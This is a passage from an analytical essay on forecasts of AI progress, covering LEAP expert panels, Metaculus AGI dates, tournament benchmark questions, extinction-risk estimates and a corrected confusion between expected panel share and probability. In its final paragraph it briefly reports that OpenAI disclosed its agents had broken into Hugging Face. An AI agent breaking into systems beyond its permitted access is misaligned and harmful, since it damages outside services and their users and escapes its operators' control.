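Nine months of regular questions about AI could have caused some of the experts' shifts on Silver's scale. The public's answers barely changed, which is mild evidence that repeated polling alone doesn't shift answers, but experts may react differently to being polled. Silver's scale measures how much AI will matter, not whether its effects will be bad, so a higher level isn't a warning. In the same wave, 57.5% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive.

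In the same wave, experts also forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, expected that agreement in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute gives no earlier answers to this question, so the 2050 date isn't part of a trend. It also isn't directly comparable with AI Impacts' 2042, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panelists don't agree this century. When that chance is included, the experts' forecast probability of agreement is 40% by 2050, passes 50% in the late 2050s and reaches 60% by 2065.

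### A share that became a probability

LEAP's first report, in November 2025, included a question on the state of AI in 2030. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of panelists would eventually say that reality was closest to each. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The report mistakenly presented this expected share of panelists as the probability of rapid progress.

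The two are easy to confuse but can be far apart. Let *p* be an expert's probability that progress will be rapid. Let *h* be the share of panelists who she thinks would choose "rapid" if it was, and *f* the share who would choose it if it wasn't. The percentage she should give is

expected share = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

| Choose "rapid" if progress is rapid | Choose "rapid" if it is not | Her probability of rapid progress if she answers 23% |
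|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 70% | 0% | 33% |

The share of the panel that an expert expects to see rapid progress matches the expert's own probability of rapid progress only if the expert expects the panel to be unanimous. An expert who thinks a fifth of the panel will always see rapid progress can answer 23% while thinking rapid progress very unlikely.

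A writer called titotal pointed out the mistake on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, and the institute corrected it. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the launch announcement, the report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology blogger, was still repeating the old version in December, writing that the average expert saw only a 23% chance of that scenario.

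The institute had a good reason for the unusual question, since a vote among panelists gives a vague scenario a definite outcome that the institute can score. Its AGI question in wave 8 also depends on what panelists will say, but it asks for the chance that more than half will agree. The answer is a proper probability, but of a majority opinion rather than of AGI itself. The result will also depend on who is on the panel by then.

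### Why Metaculus moved the other way

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast an event and revise the forecast at any time. Grace and colleagues report that its users' median date for the first general AI system moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 by January 2025. Metaculus's list of AGI questions (July 2026) showed a median of October 2032, from about 1,900 forecasters. The median for "weakly general AI", a less demanding milestone, had also moved later since August 2025, to August 2028.

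The shift to later dates on Metaculus doesn't contradict the AI Impacts surveys. Between 2023 and early 2025, the forecasts in both series moved to earlier dates. The last AI Impacts answers date from December 2024, before the Metaculus forecasts reversed direction, and nobody knows what the same researchers would say now.

The date on Metaculus may have moved later only because time passed without the event. In January 2025, a date in the middle of 2031 was six and a half years away. A forecaster who thinks the event is equally likely in every year, if it hasn't happened yet, would still say six and a half years in July 2026, which means January 2033. A forecaster with a bell-shaped distribution around 2031 and a standard deviation of three years would have moved the date by only about two months. Depending on the shape of people's forecasts, the passage of time could account for anything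 from a small part of the move to all of it.

A second possibility is that the membership changed. Metaculus doesn't draw a sample, so a burst of publicity can bring in users with different views from those who forecast earlier. The wording could matter too, since the general-AI question is about a system that somebody has "devised, tested, and publicly announced", while AI Impacts asks what would be feasible. If forecasters come to expect companies to delay announcements, they should give a later date on Metaculus even if their view of the technology hasn't changed.

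LEAP is the only one of the expert series that covers the same months, and its panelists raised their expectations while the Metaculus dates moved later. But they were forecasting how much AI will matter in 2040. Someone can expect advanced AI to arrive a year later than they used to and still raise their estimate of how much it will matter in 2040.

### What the resolved questions show

A few forecasts can already be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters made predictions about both the next few years and the rest of the century. Since then, 38 of the questions have resolved, including several on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do. Both groups underestimated how well AI systems would do on these tests.

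LEAP's panelists may be repeating the error. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks that a system completes 80% of the time, counting length in hours of skilled human work. The record was 1.5 hours when wave 8 opened, and the median expert in that wave expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the wave closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. Five-sixths of the increase expected by the end of the year had therefore happened within three weeks of the wave's opening.

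Their forecasts also fit together badly, and an organiser can see this before any outcome is known. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. At that pace the record would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert gave 2030. The superforecasters' forecast of 2028 is closer. The experts may have had reasons to expect a sharp slowdown, or they may have answered the two questions separately.

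Errors of this kind give some reason to think that the forecast dates for advanced AI are also too late. This evidence is limited because the benchmark questions aren't independent. Forecasters who misjudge the general speed of AI progress will be wrong about all of them, much as one financial crisis caused dozens of missed recessions. Doing every job also requires more than doing well on tests.

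Near-term accuracy is even less informative about extinction forecasts. In the tournament, AI experts put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as high. Suppose both groups see no danger unless progress is fast. An expert could reach 3% from a 75% chance of fast progress and a 4% risk of extinction if it happens. A superforecaster could reach about 0.4% from a 20% chance of fast progress and a 2% risk. If benchmarks then convince both that progress will be fast, their forecasts become 4% and 2%, and the gap shrinks to a factor of two. But the superforecaster could also have agreed with the expert on the 75% and put the risk at 0.5%. The same news would then move the forecasts to 4% and 0.5%, still a factor of eight apart. The resolved questions test beliefs about the speed of progress, while the larger disagreement may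 be about what happens afterwards.

### Which shifts hold up

| Shift | Status | Data that would settle the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 to 2022 | No clear change, since tasks and occupations moved in opposite directions | None needed |
| AI researchers' date, 2060 to 2047 | Well established for published authors; the new venues and chance explain little of it | Answers from people who took part in both waves |
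| AI researchers' date, 2047 to 2042 | Likely, but the fall in response rates could explain it | The same, with a follow-up of people who stopped replying |
| Median risk of extinction, 5% to 10% | A small real rise, exaggerated by round numbers | The full distribution of answers in each wave |
| LEAP panelists on AI's importance in 2040 | Established for those who stayed; says nothing about danger | Newcomers who join at random times, to measure the effect of practice |
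| Metaculus dates, 2025 to 2026 | Unclear, because the calendar and turnover could both cause it | Revisions by users who forecast at both times |

AI Impacts could supply much of the missing information cheaply. It writes to researchers by name, so it could give each one a permanent number and report how answers change among those who respond twice, without naming anyone. It could also survey a small group of employees at companies that no longer publish much, and report their answers separately.

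LEAP is better suited to measuring warnings. In late spring 2026, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the institute asked its forecasters how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. They answered before OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. If the institute asks the same people the same question again, with the same end date, it can measure how much that summer's events changed their minds.
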